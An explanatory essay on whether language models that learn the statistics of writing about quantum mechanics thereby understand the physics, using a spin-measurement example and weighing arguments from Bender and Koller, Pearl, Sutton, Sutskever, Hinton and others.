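# Does learning the statistics of writing about a field amount to understanding it? Language models and quantum mechanics

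## Text prediction and the quantum mechanics example

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a piece of text. To build the large models behind today's chatbots, developers first collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust a neural network until it predicts that text well. The text includes lecture notes, research papers, exam solutions and forum arguments about quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms and electrons. A model that predicts such writing well can also produce more of it. Some people think such a model has learned only how physicists write, while others think no system could predict the writing so well without also learning the physics.

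Quantum mechanics is a convenient test case for this disagreement. Its exercises have exact numerical answers, so wrong answers are easy to spot. Physicists also disagree about what it means to understand the theory. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) note in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that critics have long said quantum mechanics offers an effective way to calculate but no conceptual understanding.

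### How a language model predicts text

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain the usual method in the chapter *Words and Tokens* of their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. A program starts with single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens. A word that wasn't in the sample can still be built from parts, as "lower" can from "low" and "er". The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens.

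Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is cut to four words for teaching. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" and a cue for an answer, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" is added, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

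The target of training is the text distribution, which is the probability of each possible continuation of the text so far in a body of human writing. Nobody can write this distribution down, so the training program scores the model on the token that actually came next. The score at each position, called the surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With base-2 logarithms, surprise is measured in bits, and a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The surprise is −log₂ 0.44, or about 1.2 bits, if the sentence above continues with "all", and about 3.6 bits if it continues with "that". The average over all positions is the cross-entropy loss. The program changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

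A short calculation shows where the lowest loss lies. Suppose that after some context human writing continues with token i in a fraction pᵢ of cases, and that the model gives this token the probability qᵢ. The average loss is

L(q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

A model that used the fractions pᵢ themselves would have the loss L(p), and the difference between the two is

L(q) − L(p) = Σ pᵢ log₂ (pᵢ/qᵢ).

This difference is never negative. For every positive number x, ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting x = qᵢ/pᵢ, multiplying by pᵢ and adding up gives Σ pᵢ ln (qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 0, because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Inverting the fraction changes the sign of the logarithm, so L(q) is at least L(p), and the two are equal only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. The remaining loss, L(p), is the entropy of the writing. No predictor can remove it, because people could have continued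 the text in different ways.

The textbook's chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a race among eight horses, whose chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, and 1/64 for each of the other four. A code for the winner that fits these odds needs 2 bits per race on average, while one that treats all eight horses alike needs 3. A forecaster who ignored the odds and gave every horse a 1/8 chance would therefore use one extra bit per race on average.

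The formula for the loss has no term for electrons or for truth. The loss is lowest when the network's predicted probabilities match those of the text, whatever the text is about and however wrong it may be. The loss also doesn't depend on how the network arrives at its predictions, which may be by storing phrases, computing with the laws of physics, or some mixture of the two.

### Ideal, trained and deployed models

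Arguments about language models often shift between an imagined perfect predictor, a real network that has only learned to predict text, and a product that people use, but a claim that is true of one can be false of another.

An ideal text model would match the text distribution exactly, which no trained model does. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves results about an ideal model but cautions that in practice we only have a sample of a language, and that current networks may estimate the probability of rare text too poorly for the method to work on ordinary sentences.

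An ideal text model is not an ideal physicist, because it reproduces the mistakes people make in writing. If one in ten written answers to an exercise contains a particular mistake, the model produces that mistake one time in ten. It does so less often after the opening of a careful textbook and more often after the opening of a muddled forum post, matching how often the writers of such texts make the mistake.

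A base model is a network trained only to predict text. With a finite size and training set, it approximates the text distribution. Kalai and colleagues work out one consequence for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model can be expected to give false birthdays in at least 20% of cases, even if every sentence in the training text is true. The model could avoid these errors by always producing "I don't know", but then its probabilities would differ from those of the text and its loss would rise.

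A law of physics, unlike a birthday, is a short pattern that underlies a great many sentences, and someone who knows the pattern can apply it to a case that no text mentions. The birthday bound therefore has little bearing on physics. Kalai and colleagues describe another category that fits better, errors from a poor model, where a pattern exists but the network either cannot represent it or has not fitted it well.

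Errors can also build up when a base model writes at length, because it continues from its own output, mistakes included, whereas in training it makes each prediction from real human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) identifies this accumulation of error as the main problem with long outputs. A model might therefore give nearly the right probabilities for each single line of a derivation and still go wrong by the twentieth line.

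A proof about the ideal case can mislead if it makes wrong assumptions about human writers. Theory had suggested a way to use the probabilities of sentences to test whether one sentence logically follows from another. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried a similar test on trained models and found that it worked well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. They attributed the reversal to people repeating themselves more than the theory had assumed. When a trained model disagrees with a theorem, the cause may therefore be the model's training or the theorem's assumptions about people.

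Most people encounter language models as deployed systems. Developers make these by giving a base model post-training, which is any later training that changes its behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin describe two common stages: one in which the model learns from instructions paired with correct responses, and one in which it learns from pairs of answers where people have marked the better one. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with answers a program can check, such as numbers or code. They may then connect the model to tools like a search engine or a calculator.

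Post-training replaces the objective of matching the text distribution, and the effect is measurable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave its answers matched well with how often those answers were right. Afterwards, they matched less well. GPT-4 is an old model, but the change of objective that caused this shift is not unique to it.

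Post-training can also add abilities. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. The task is hard partly because the network receives tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, instead of eight letters. If the two models learned from similar text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the text alone does not explain the difference between them.

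Current frontier systems are deployed systems in this sense. When one of them solves a problem in quantum mechanics, the ability may come from reinforcement learning rather than text prediction, so its success is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text prediction alone. A theorem about the ideal text model is equally weak evidence about what a chatbot will do.

### The spin example

Quantum mechanics assigns a probability to each possible result of a measurement, but in general it does not fix which result occurs. The simplest case is the spin of a particle such as an electron, a property that makes it behave in some ways like a tiny magnet. The electron is a spin-1/2 particle, so a measurement of its spin along any axis has only two possible results, "up" and "down".

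Suppose an experimenter prepares the particle with its spin along some direction, so that a measurement along that direction would certainly give "up". She then measures the spin along an axis at an angle θ to that direction. The theory describes the particle by two numbers called amplitudes, cos(θ/2) for "up" and sin(θ/2) for "down", and the square of each amplitude is the probability of that result. The probability of "up" is therefore cos²(θ/2). If θ is 60 degrees, this is cos²(30°) = (√3/2)² = 3/4, so about 750 of a thousand particles prepared this way come out "up".

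A common mistake is to forget to halve the angle. The formula then becomes cos²θ, which gives 1/4 for 60 degrees. The mistake is easy to make because cos²θ is the correct formula for the chance that a particle of polarised light passes a filter turned by the angle θ. Both formulas therefore appear in sound physics writing, often a few pages apart.

| Angle θ | Chance of "up", cos²(θ/2) | The slip, cos²θ |
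|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 90° | 1/2 | 0 |
| 120° | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 |

At 180 degrees the slip gives the absurd result that a particle prepared to point down is certain to be measured "up", but at 120 degrees it happens to give the right answer. An examiner who asked only about 120 degrees could not tell whether a student or a language model knew the rule or had it wrong.

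The example contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is the probability that the particle comes out "up", which is 3/4 at 60 degrees. The other is the probability that a text continues with "3/4" after stating the exercise. If nine writers in ten get the answer right and the tenth makes the slip, the second probability is 0.9, and the model must assign "3/4" a probability of 0.9 to reach the lowest loss.

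The two probabilities would coincide in a laboratory log that only records results at 60 degrees, such as "up, up, down, up". A model that gives "up" a probability of 3/4 at each entry has an average loss of about 0.81 bits, and one that follows the slip and gives 1/4 has a loss of about 1.60 bits. Training a model to predict this log therefore directly trains it to get the physics right. The connection is less direct for most writing about quantum mechanics, which is explanation, argument and worked algebra.

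### The question and the three answers

Three more terms recur in the debate. A world model is a system's internal representation of the state and rules of what the data describe, which the system uses to produce its output. Researchers differ over the exact criteria. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the angle θ, from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Grounding is a connection between words and the things they refer to that is made through something other than more words, such as a student turning the magnet and watching the counts change.

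If a system's next-token probabilities exactly or nearly match the text distribution for writing about quantum mechanics, does it follow that the system understands quantum mechanics, or only that it has a good model of the writing? Experiments can help answer this for base models, but only argument and mathematics can settle it for the ideal text model.

Some researchers argue that learning the statistics of writing about a field does not amount to understanding it. In Mitchell and Krakauer's summary of this view, predicting words teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, because the model has no experience of the world and no mental model of it. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, gives a description of these systems that such researchers could accept: they are designed to learn language from statistical patterns in human text,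 without explicit rules or semantic grounding.

Another answer is yes. According to Pietsch (2026) in *Words as Difference Makers*, Ilya Sutskever, former chief scientist of OpenAI, claims that trying to predict the next word drives a model to discover the hidden laws that generated the data, and so to build a world model.

The remaining answer is that it depends on what kind of understanding is meant. Mitchell and Krakauer lean toward this view, suggesting that very large systems of statistical correlations might be a new, nonhuman form of understanding, with different strengths and limits from those of human concepts.

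Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 natural-language processing researchers, in which 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". The statement was about what a text-only model could do in principle, so the result is little evidence of what researchers thought about deployed systems. Respondents also had to decide for themselves which senses of "understand" were trivial.

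## The case that modelling the writing is not learning the physics

The argument that a language model learns the writing and misses the physics has four premises.

1. A base model's training target is the text distribution of human writing.
2. That distribution is a fact about writers, and it includes their mistakes and their loose talk.
3. A system could match the distribution, as closely as any test can detect, without having the theory of quantum mechanics.
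4. To understand quantum mechanics, a system needs the theory and some connection to the particles that the theory describes.

If all four premises are true, a model could pass any test of how well it predicts writing about quantum mechanics and still not understand quantum mechanics. This version of the argument has no known originator. It adapts to physics a general argument against language models that linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have made in different forms. Some of them would reject one of the premises as stated here.

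The last premise requires both the theory and the connection, so critics can reach the conclusion by arguing that either is missing. Some argue that predicting text leaves out the theory. Others argue that text alone cannot connect words to things, even if the model gets every equation right.

### Copying the writers' mistakes

The first premise follows from the formula for the loss. It holds for base models but not for deployed systems, so the argument is about what a model can get from text prediction alone.

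A worked example shows what the second premise amounts to. Suppose 80% of the authors who write out the 60-degree spin exercise give the right answer, 3/4, while 20% forget to halve the angle and give 1/4. A model that copies those shares has an average loss of

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits.

A model that puts 99% on the right answer and 1% on the wrong one has an average loss of

−0.8 log₂ 0.99 − 0.2 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 1.34 bits.

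The second model is better at physics but has nearly twice the loss. Almost all of that loss comes from authors' mistakes, each of which adds about 6.6 bits to the total. Further training would make the model answer 1/4 more often, until it did so one time in five.

Much of the text that contains the word "quantum" isn't by physicists. Advertisers sell quantum healing, self-help authors claim that quantum theory lets thoughts shape reality, and journalists use "quantum leap" for a huge change, although physicists mean a jump between energy levels of something as small as an atom. Unless developers filter such text out, the model is trained to predict it too, and each token of it has the same weight in the loss as a token from a textbook.

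Defenders of language models have a good reply to the 80/20 example. A model predicts the answer from the text before it, and that text often shows what kind of author is writing. Suppose half of the solutions come from careful authors, 98% of whom get the exercise right, and half from hasty ones, 62% of whom do. The overall share of right answers is 80%, but a model that tells the two groups apart has an average loss of about 0.55 bits instead of 0.72. If an author has already written that half of 60 is 30, the next result is almost certain to be 3/4, and the loss there is close to zero. A good predictor therefore has to separate the texts that lead to the right answer from those that lead to the wrong one, which seems to require telling right answers from wrong ones.

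Critics reply that the model has only learned which answer careful authors give. Careful authors are usually right about spin, so this exercise can't distinguish learning their answers from learning the physics. The difference would show if careful authors shared a mistake, for example if every good textbook had copied the same wrong value from an old paper. The model with the lowest loss would reproduce that value in its most careful style, even if derivations elsewhere in the text contradicted it, because correcting the value would make the model worse at predicting the textbooks.

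Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, makes a similar point more generally. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models have no ground truth, because nothing in their training defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that brings reward, and someone who predicts the weather can check the prediction against whether it rains.

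The rejoinder succeeds against the claim that text prediction rewards truth as such, but it doesn't show that the model has failed to learn the physics. An experienced examiner can often guess which students will write 1/4 because she knows both the correct rule and the common ways to get it wrong. A model that matches both careful and hasty authors might work in the same way. The errors in the text distribution are compatible with either a model that has the theory or one that doesn't, so the critic still needs the third premise.

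### Predicting what people say and predicting what happens

Sutton's main objection is that language models copy people who have a model of the world, which doesn't give the language models one of their own. For him, a world model lets you predict what will happen, whereas a language model can predict "what a person would say". Patel objected that next-token prediction already consists of predicting and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is the model's own action, and that predicting it is different from predicting what the world will do in response. He added that the model doesn't change when something unexpected happens in a conversation.

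This last complaint is about systems whose weights stay fixed after training, and it has little to do with whether they learned from text. A physicist who lost the ability to form new memories would still understand quantum mechanics. The distinction between predicting what people write and predicting what happens in the world is more relevant, but it is less clear-cut than Sutton makes it. It disappears in a laboratory log of spin results, because the writer's next entry is the next measurement. It is clearer for explanation and argument.

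Sutton also makes an exception for mathematics. When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modelling the physical world, which a system has to learn about by seeing what happens. Quantum mechanics involves both. Getting from the amplitudes to 3/4 is a calculation from assumptions, but people needed experiments to learn that electrons follow the rule. Sutton's position therefore seems to allow that a language model could do the exercises very well, though he would deny that it had learned anything about electrons for itself.

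Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of cause and effect, once appeared to have a proof that such systems must fail. He sorts questions onto a "ladder of causation" with three levels. The lowest is association, such as how long smokers tend to live. The next is intervention, such as how long someone would live if we made him smoke. The highest is counterfactuals, such as whether a healthy 80-year-old smoker would be healthier if he had never smoked. Pearl showed that data from one level cannot answer questions about a higher level without further assumptions. A system that only fits patterns in observed data should therefore be limited to questions about association.

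ChatGPT made Pearl reconsider, as he told Mackenzie (2023) in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. He asked it whether a prisoner shot by two riflemen, both of whom fire whenever their captain signals, would have lived if the first had held his fire. After some prompting, it answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second man's shot was enough to kill him. Pearl concluded that his restrictions "do not hold anymore" when the data are text, since people write about interventions and counterfactuals and a model can pick up what they wrote.

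The concession matters for the spin example because the rule cos²(θ/2) is already information about an intervention: it describes what will happen if an experimenter turns her magnet to the angle θ. The rule is in the textbooks, and Pearl's ladder gives no reason why a model trained on them couldn't learn it.

Pearl still denies that language models work out such things for themselves. In January 2026 he told Harris, in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, that they summarise world models "authored by people like you and me" and don't discover those models from data. His example was that a language model usually learns about a treatment from doctors' articles rather than from hospital records, and the doctors already had a view of the disease when they interpreted those records. He told Ryan Peterman in another interview, *Turing Award Winner*, that the summary also inherits the authors'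 biases.

Pearl also told Mackenzie that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own, and that it would need fresh prompting for a problem about inoculations with the same structure as the firing squad problem. His judgement of an early chatbot is weak evidence about systems built three years later. The test he described to Peterman is more useful. In it, the system gets raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, and some experiments to run, but no access to the articles, and has to work out what it can. Pearl predicted that language models would fail, but he had no trial to report.

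Most physics students would fail an equivalent test. They learn the spin rule from books, and very few could have found it from a list of counts. Pearl accepts that people can learn a great deal about causes from books whose authors learned from other books. He thinks people differ from language models because they are born with a causal template that they update. If so, the test measures the ability to discover a theory, which is more than people usually require before saying that a student understands one.

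### How far a lookup table could get

The simplest example of a system that gives right answers without a theory is a lookup table, a list of questions with the answer written next to each. For the spin exercise with whole-number angles from 0 to 180 degrees, the table would need 181 rows. It would answer all of them correctly without computing a cosine, and an examiner who asked only these questions couldn't distinguish it from a physicist.

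The table grows quickly as measurements are added. Suppose the experimenter measures the particle several times, each time along an axis turned by some whole number of degrees from the last one, and asks for the chance that every result is "up". For two measurements the table needs 181², or 32,761 rows. For five it needs about 194 billion. A student needs only the original rule, and can apply it five times and multiply the probabilities.

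A table for ordinary text would be far larger. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁶ possible passages of 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of these passages are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list.

The table's support for the third premise depends on whether the premise is about ideal text models or trained networks. An ideal text model is defined only by its probabilities, so an impossibly large table containing the right probabilities would count as one. Anyone who thinks a table understands nothing must therefore accept that matching the text distribution doesn't guarantee understanding. But a trained network has far too few weights to store such a table, so we can learn little from the example about how a network gets its answers.

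Pearl has used the size of the table to argue in the opposite direction. He told Peterman that a system which faked its answers to causal questions would need "super exponential memory", because the number of cases grows so fast with the number of variables. He said faking is so hard that a system which passes a demanding enough test must not be faking. But he thinks language models avoid this problem by taking answers that people have already worked out.

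Borrowing answers only helps when somebody has answered the question, or one very like it. Probably nobody has published the answer for five measurements at 17, 43, 88, 102 and 9 degrees. A model that reliably solves new problems of this kind has to do something equivalent to applying the spin rule and multiplying, which is part of the theory. It may be a small part, since a network could have separate shortcuts for the kinds of problem people usually set and go wrong on anything else. The third premise therefore holds for a short test with known questions, but becomes harder to defend as the questions become newer and more varied.

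### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known argument that text cannot supply the connection between words and things. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate. They treat this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention. To understand e is to recover the right i. A model trained only on form receives the expressions but never the intentions, so they conclude that it has no way to learn the relation.

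In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it spots statistical patterns very well and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies with something B often sent in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!". A accepts this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but O has no useful advice to give.

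Bender and Koller expect the messages of their octopus, O, to drift away from what B would have sent, because people keep having new things to say and O would need to memorise infinitely many replies. So O isn't their example of a perfect mimic that understands nothing, though people often take it for one. They think a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They therefore reject the third premise, at least for a test that sensitive, and predict that there are things such systems will be unable to do.

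Bender and Koller ran a small test of the prediction on GPT-2, a base model from 2019. When they asked it for help with the bear, it produced advice such as punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times. Four continuations gave a wrong number (seven, six, ten and five), and the other gave no number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model.

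Later base models add small numbers without trouble, so that forecast was wrong. This matters for physics because Bender and Koller had treated arithmetic as an external world that words must connect to, like the world of coconuts. If a model can learn to add from text, it might also learn to square a cosine from text. The octopus could then listen to two physicists on the cable and eventually send back 3/4 without knowing which object on the island was the magnet.

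In a second thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but never shown a program running. Asking this model for a program's output seems unfair, and they say this is their point, because the training data leave out what the programs do. They also consider the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what output a program should give for a given input. They accept that a learner could in principle learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding.

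Measurement reports in physics papers and logs are like unit tests in code. They state that an experimenter set the magnet to a certain angle and counted a certain number of particles "up". These reports are still text, but the numbers in them came from particles. Whether a model needs special equipment to use them is partly a mathematical question, and later theorems about learning meaning from form give conditions under which it doesn't.

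Bender and Koller also point to how children learn. In one experiment, infants from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. The experiment is evidence about how people begin to learn a language, but it is less informative about a physics student, who already has a language and learns most of what she knows about electrons from reading.

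### Symbols without a reader

Bender returned to the subject in 2021 with Timnit Gebru and two other co-authors, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. The paper was largely about the risks of large models, such as their environmental cost and the biases they pick up, but people remember it mostly for its title. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. According to the paper, a language model stitches together pieces of language based on how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase restates the octopus argument vividly but adds little to it. It also understates what a model can do, since a parrot could not work out a spin problem that nobody had written down before. But a model's success on such problems wouldn't settle whether its words refer to anything.

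Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, go further than Bender and Koller. They were answering the philosopher Anders Søgaard who, by their account, had argued that machines can learn how words relate to one another in valid inference, and could also learn what words refer to if given input from sensors. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a language model is a mathematical fit to the distribution of symbols in a sample of text. People form sentences with intentions, but writing a sentence down breaks the direct link to those intentions and leaves only a trace of them in how the symbols are arranged. In their view, only a human reader can turn that arrangement back into meaning.

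Landgrebe and Smith give the example of theorem provers, programs that derive formulas from axioms by fixed rules. A theorem prover can be completely reliable, yet as far as they know, nobody has suggested that it understands its formulas. The comparison suits quantum mechanics because so much of the subject consists of deriving formulas. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, a network could contain the whole mathematical theory and use it without error, but without understanding any of it.

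Part of their case is that a model's output gets worse when the input is unlike its training text, and that the model may then invent journal articles or whole valleys in Switzerland. Better models could weaken that evidence but not their main claim, which rests on the view that understanding requires intentions and consciousness and that no machine can have either. They defend that view at length in a separate book, but their reply to Søgaard gives a reader who doesn't already share it little reason to accept that inference is, as they put it, "an exclusively human capability".

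The same view makes Landgrebe and Smith's position hard to use in a dispute about physics. If a model passed every quantum mechanics exam and then solved an open problem, they would have no reason to change their minds. Someone who thinks understanding a theory means being able to use and explain it would say Landgrebe and Smith are talking about something else.

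## The case that good enough prediction requires the physics

The opposing argument denies that a system could match the text distribution without having the theory of quantum mechanics. Its defenders can accept that training rewards a base model only for predicting text, and that the text is full of mistakes. But they point out that what people write depends partly on the world. A physicist types "638" into a results table because 638 particles came out "up", and other physicists' tables agree with hers because they measured the same kind of particle. The particles' behavior therefore produces patterns in the text, even though the loss formula has no term for particles.

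A list of all these patterns, like the lookup table, would be far too large for a network to store. A rule that generates them takes much less space and also covers cases nobody has written down. The most compact way to predict a large amount of writing about the world is therefore to represent what caused it. Training keeps reducing the loss, and after the easy reductions, a network can improve further only by modelling those causes, which include the physics when the writing is about quantum mechanics.

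### Derivations and tables of measurements

Suppose a worked solution begins by stating that the magnet is at 74 degrees to the particle's original spin direction. If the solution is correct, the next two lines are cos²(37°) and 0.638. A model that has learned only that such solutions end in a three-digit decimal between 0 and 1 must spread its probability over about 1,000 candidates, so the surprisal of the answer is about 10 bits. A model that halves the angle and squares the cosine can give 0.638 nearly all the probability, which brings the surprisal close to zero whenever the author gets the answer right. Memorizing solutions helps little, since few authors will have chosen 74 degrees.

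Getting from the description of the magnet to cos²(37°) requires physics, specifically the half-angle rule, while getting from there to 0.638 takes only arithmetic.

The second case is a table of measurements. An experimenter sends 1,000 particles through the magnet at each of several angles and prints how many came out "up". A model that hasn't learned how the count depends on the angle has to spread its probability over every number from 0 to 1,000, so its average surprise is again about 10 bits per entry. A model with the spin rule predicts about 638 at 74 degrees, give or take 15, and its average surprise is about 6 bits, 4 fewer than without the rule. No predictor can average less than that, because the remaining surprise comes from chance in the measurements themselves.

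The experimenter can write this table just by counting, without the theory. A model that predicts her entries well therefore needs something she doesn't, whereas the person who writes a worked solution needs the theory too. But the model may need only a smooth curve fitted through the earlier rows, which could get it nearly all of the 4 bits without using amplitudes. The theory becomes more useful when the same model has to predict many kinds of tables, such as those for several measurements in a row or for pairs of particles, because each kind would need its own curve.

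### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2023 that training a model on human writing doesn't limit it to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. To write an entry, someone can pick 59 and 61 and multiply them to get 3,599. A predictor sees 3,599 first and has to work out that 59 comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

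*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) credits Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with a version closer to science, about a new disease. Doctors who don't understand the disease write down what happens to each patient. For example, a bat farmer comes in with a cough and later has a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To keep improving its predictions over many patients, a model eventually needs a theory of how the disease progresses, even though none of the doctors had one. The same argument applies to the physicist's table.

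Yudkowsky also applied the point to mistakes. He argued that an actress who can predict exactly which errors you will make, and then plays you on stage, is less error-prone than you are. She is much like the examiner who can guess which students will write 1/4.

His critics mostly accepted that text prediction has no ceiling at human level. They objected that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is little evidence of the abilities of a system that is nowhere near perfect at it. One of them imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with a strong code. Perfect play requires breaking the code, which is extraordinarily hard, but anyone can win a third of the time by playing at random. Similarly, predicting physics papers perfectly might require a complete theory of physics, but predicting them as well as real models do might require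 much less.

Another critic objected that networks have limited resources and will use them where they improve predictions most. Predicting a person's random slips would take enormous effort and improve predictions very little, so no realistic system would learn to do it. But the easiest way to predict systematic errors may be to run through the faulty reasoning that leads to them. The same could be true of correct reasoning. A model might get to 0.638 by copying the steps people write, such as "half of 74 is 37", which lead to the right answer for the model for the same reason that they do for people. It would then be relying on a method that people discovered, as a student does, and would not need to work out the behaviour of electrons from the counts.

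### Sutskever's and Hinton's versions

Sutskever gave his best-known statement of the argument in a March 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world". He argued that a network that compresses text very well has to extract the hidden regularities in it, and so learns a representation of the process that produced the text. He added that this representation becomes more detailed as the network predicts the next word more accurately.

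His evidence included an early experiment at OpenAI. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one of its units tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The reviewer's opinion is one of the causes of the review, so the network did find a cause by predicting text. But this cause was easy to find, because an opinion affects the choice of words throughout a review, and detecting it makes predictions slightly better all the way through.

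Sutskever's other example was a detective novel. On the last page, the detective announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that predicting that name well requires understanding the plot. Understanding the plot helps, but a reader can also do well by knowing that crime writers like to pick the person nobody suspects. Physics exercises have similar giveaways. Teachers choose angles that give neat answers, so a student who can't solve a spin problem can guess 1/2 or 3/4 and often be right.

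Sutskever went further in an interview with Patel the same month. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance. Sutskever replied that predicting well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", including the thoughts and feelings of the people who write. He argued that a good enough model could then extrapolate to what an imaginary person with far greater ability would do. He gave no evidence that a model could extrapolate this far, and said only that it should work "to a pretty decent degree".

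By November 2025 he was more critical of existing models. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a later interview with Patel (2025), he still described the training text as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", but said that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. He compared models, mainly those that have been through reinforcement learning, to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but does less well in later life than a talented classmate who practised for 100. He said that the main strengths of training on text are the amount of data and not having to think hard about which data to use, and that it is hard to understand how a model relies on those data. His positions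 in 2023 and 2025 are consistent, because very accurate prediction might require deep understanding even if today's models have found shallower ways to predict fairly well.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, made the argument more bluntly on the American television programme *60 Minutes*: "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." To demonstrate, he gave GPT-4 a riddle. Some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should the owner do so that every room is white in two years? GPT-4 answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

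In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about neural networks, annotated the interview transcript with his objections. He replied that with enough text you can do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence on record and copying what came next. He said he could do this himself with a big enough database of Ancient Greek, without understanding any Greek. He granted that language models do more than look things up.

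Hinton and Marcus are talking about different levels of accuracy, so both could be right. Copying from the nearest sentence works fairly well for common phrases but fails on a spin problem with five unusual angles. Neither says how accurate a model has to be before copying stops being enough. The painting riddle doesn't help much in answering that, because GPT-4 was a deployed system and post-training may explain part of its success.

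### What a system is trained to do and what it becomes

Critics sometimes call a language model "just a next-token predictor". Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, objected that the systems people use aren't pure text predictors. To show the difference, she asked a weak text predictor on her laptop who was president in 1880, and it produced invented biographical details in the style of a history textbook.

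Some readers answered that post-training only adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction. In response, Scott Alexander (2026) defended the base model as well in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argued that calling a system a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with what it does. Evolution shaped human beings for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a mathematics problem isn't thinking about either. He drew a closer parallel with predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. On this theory, a child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but the child has still learned to add.

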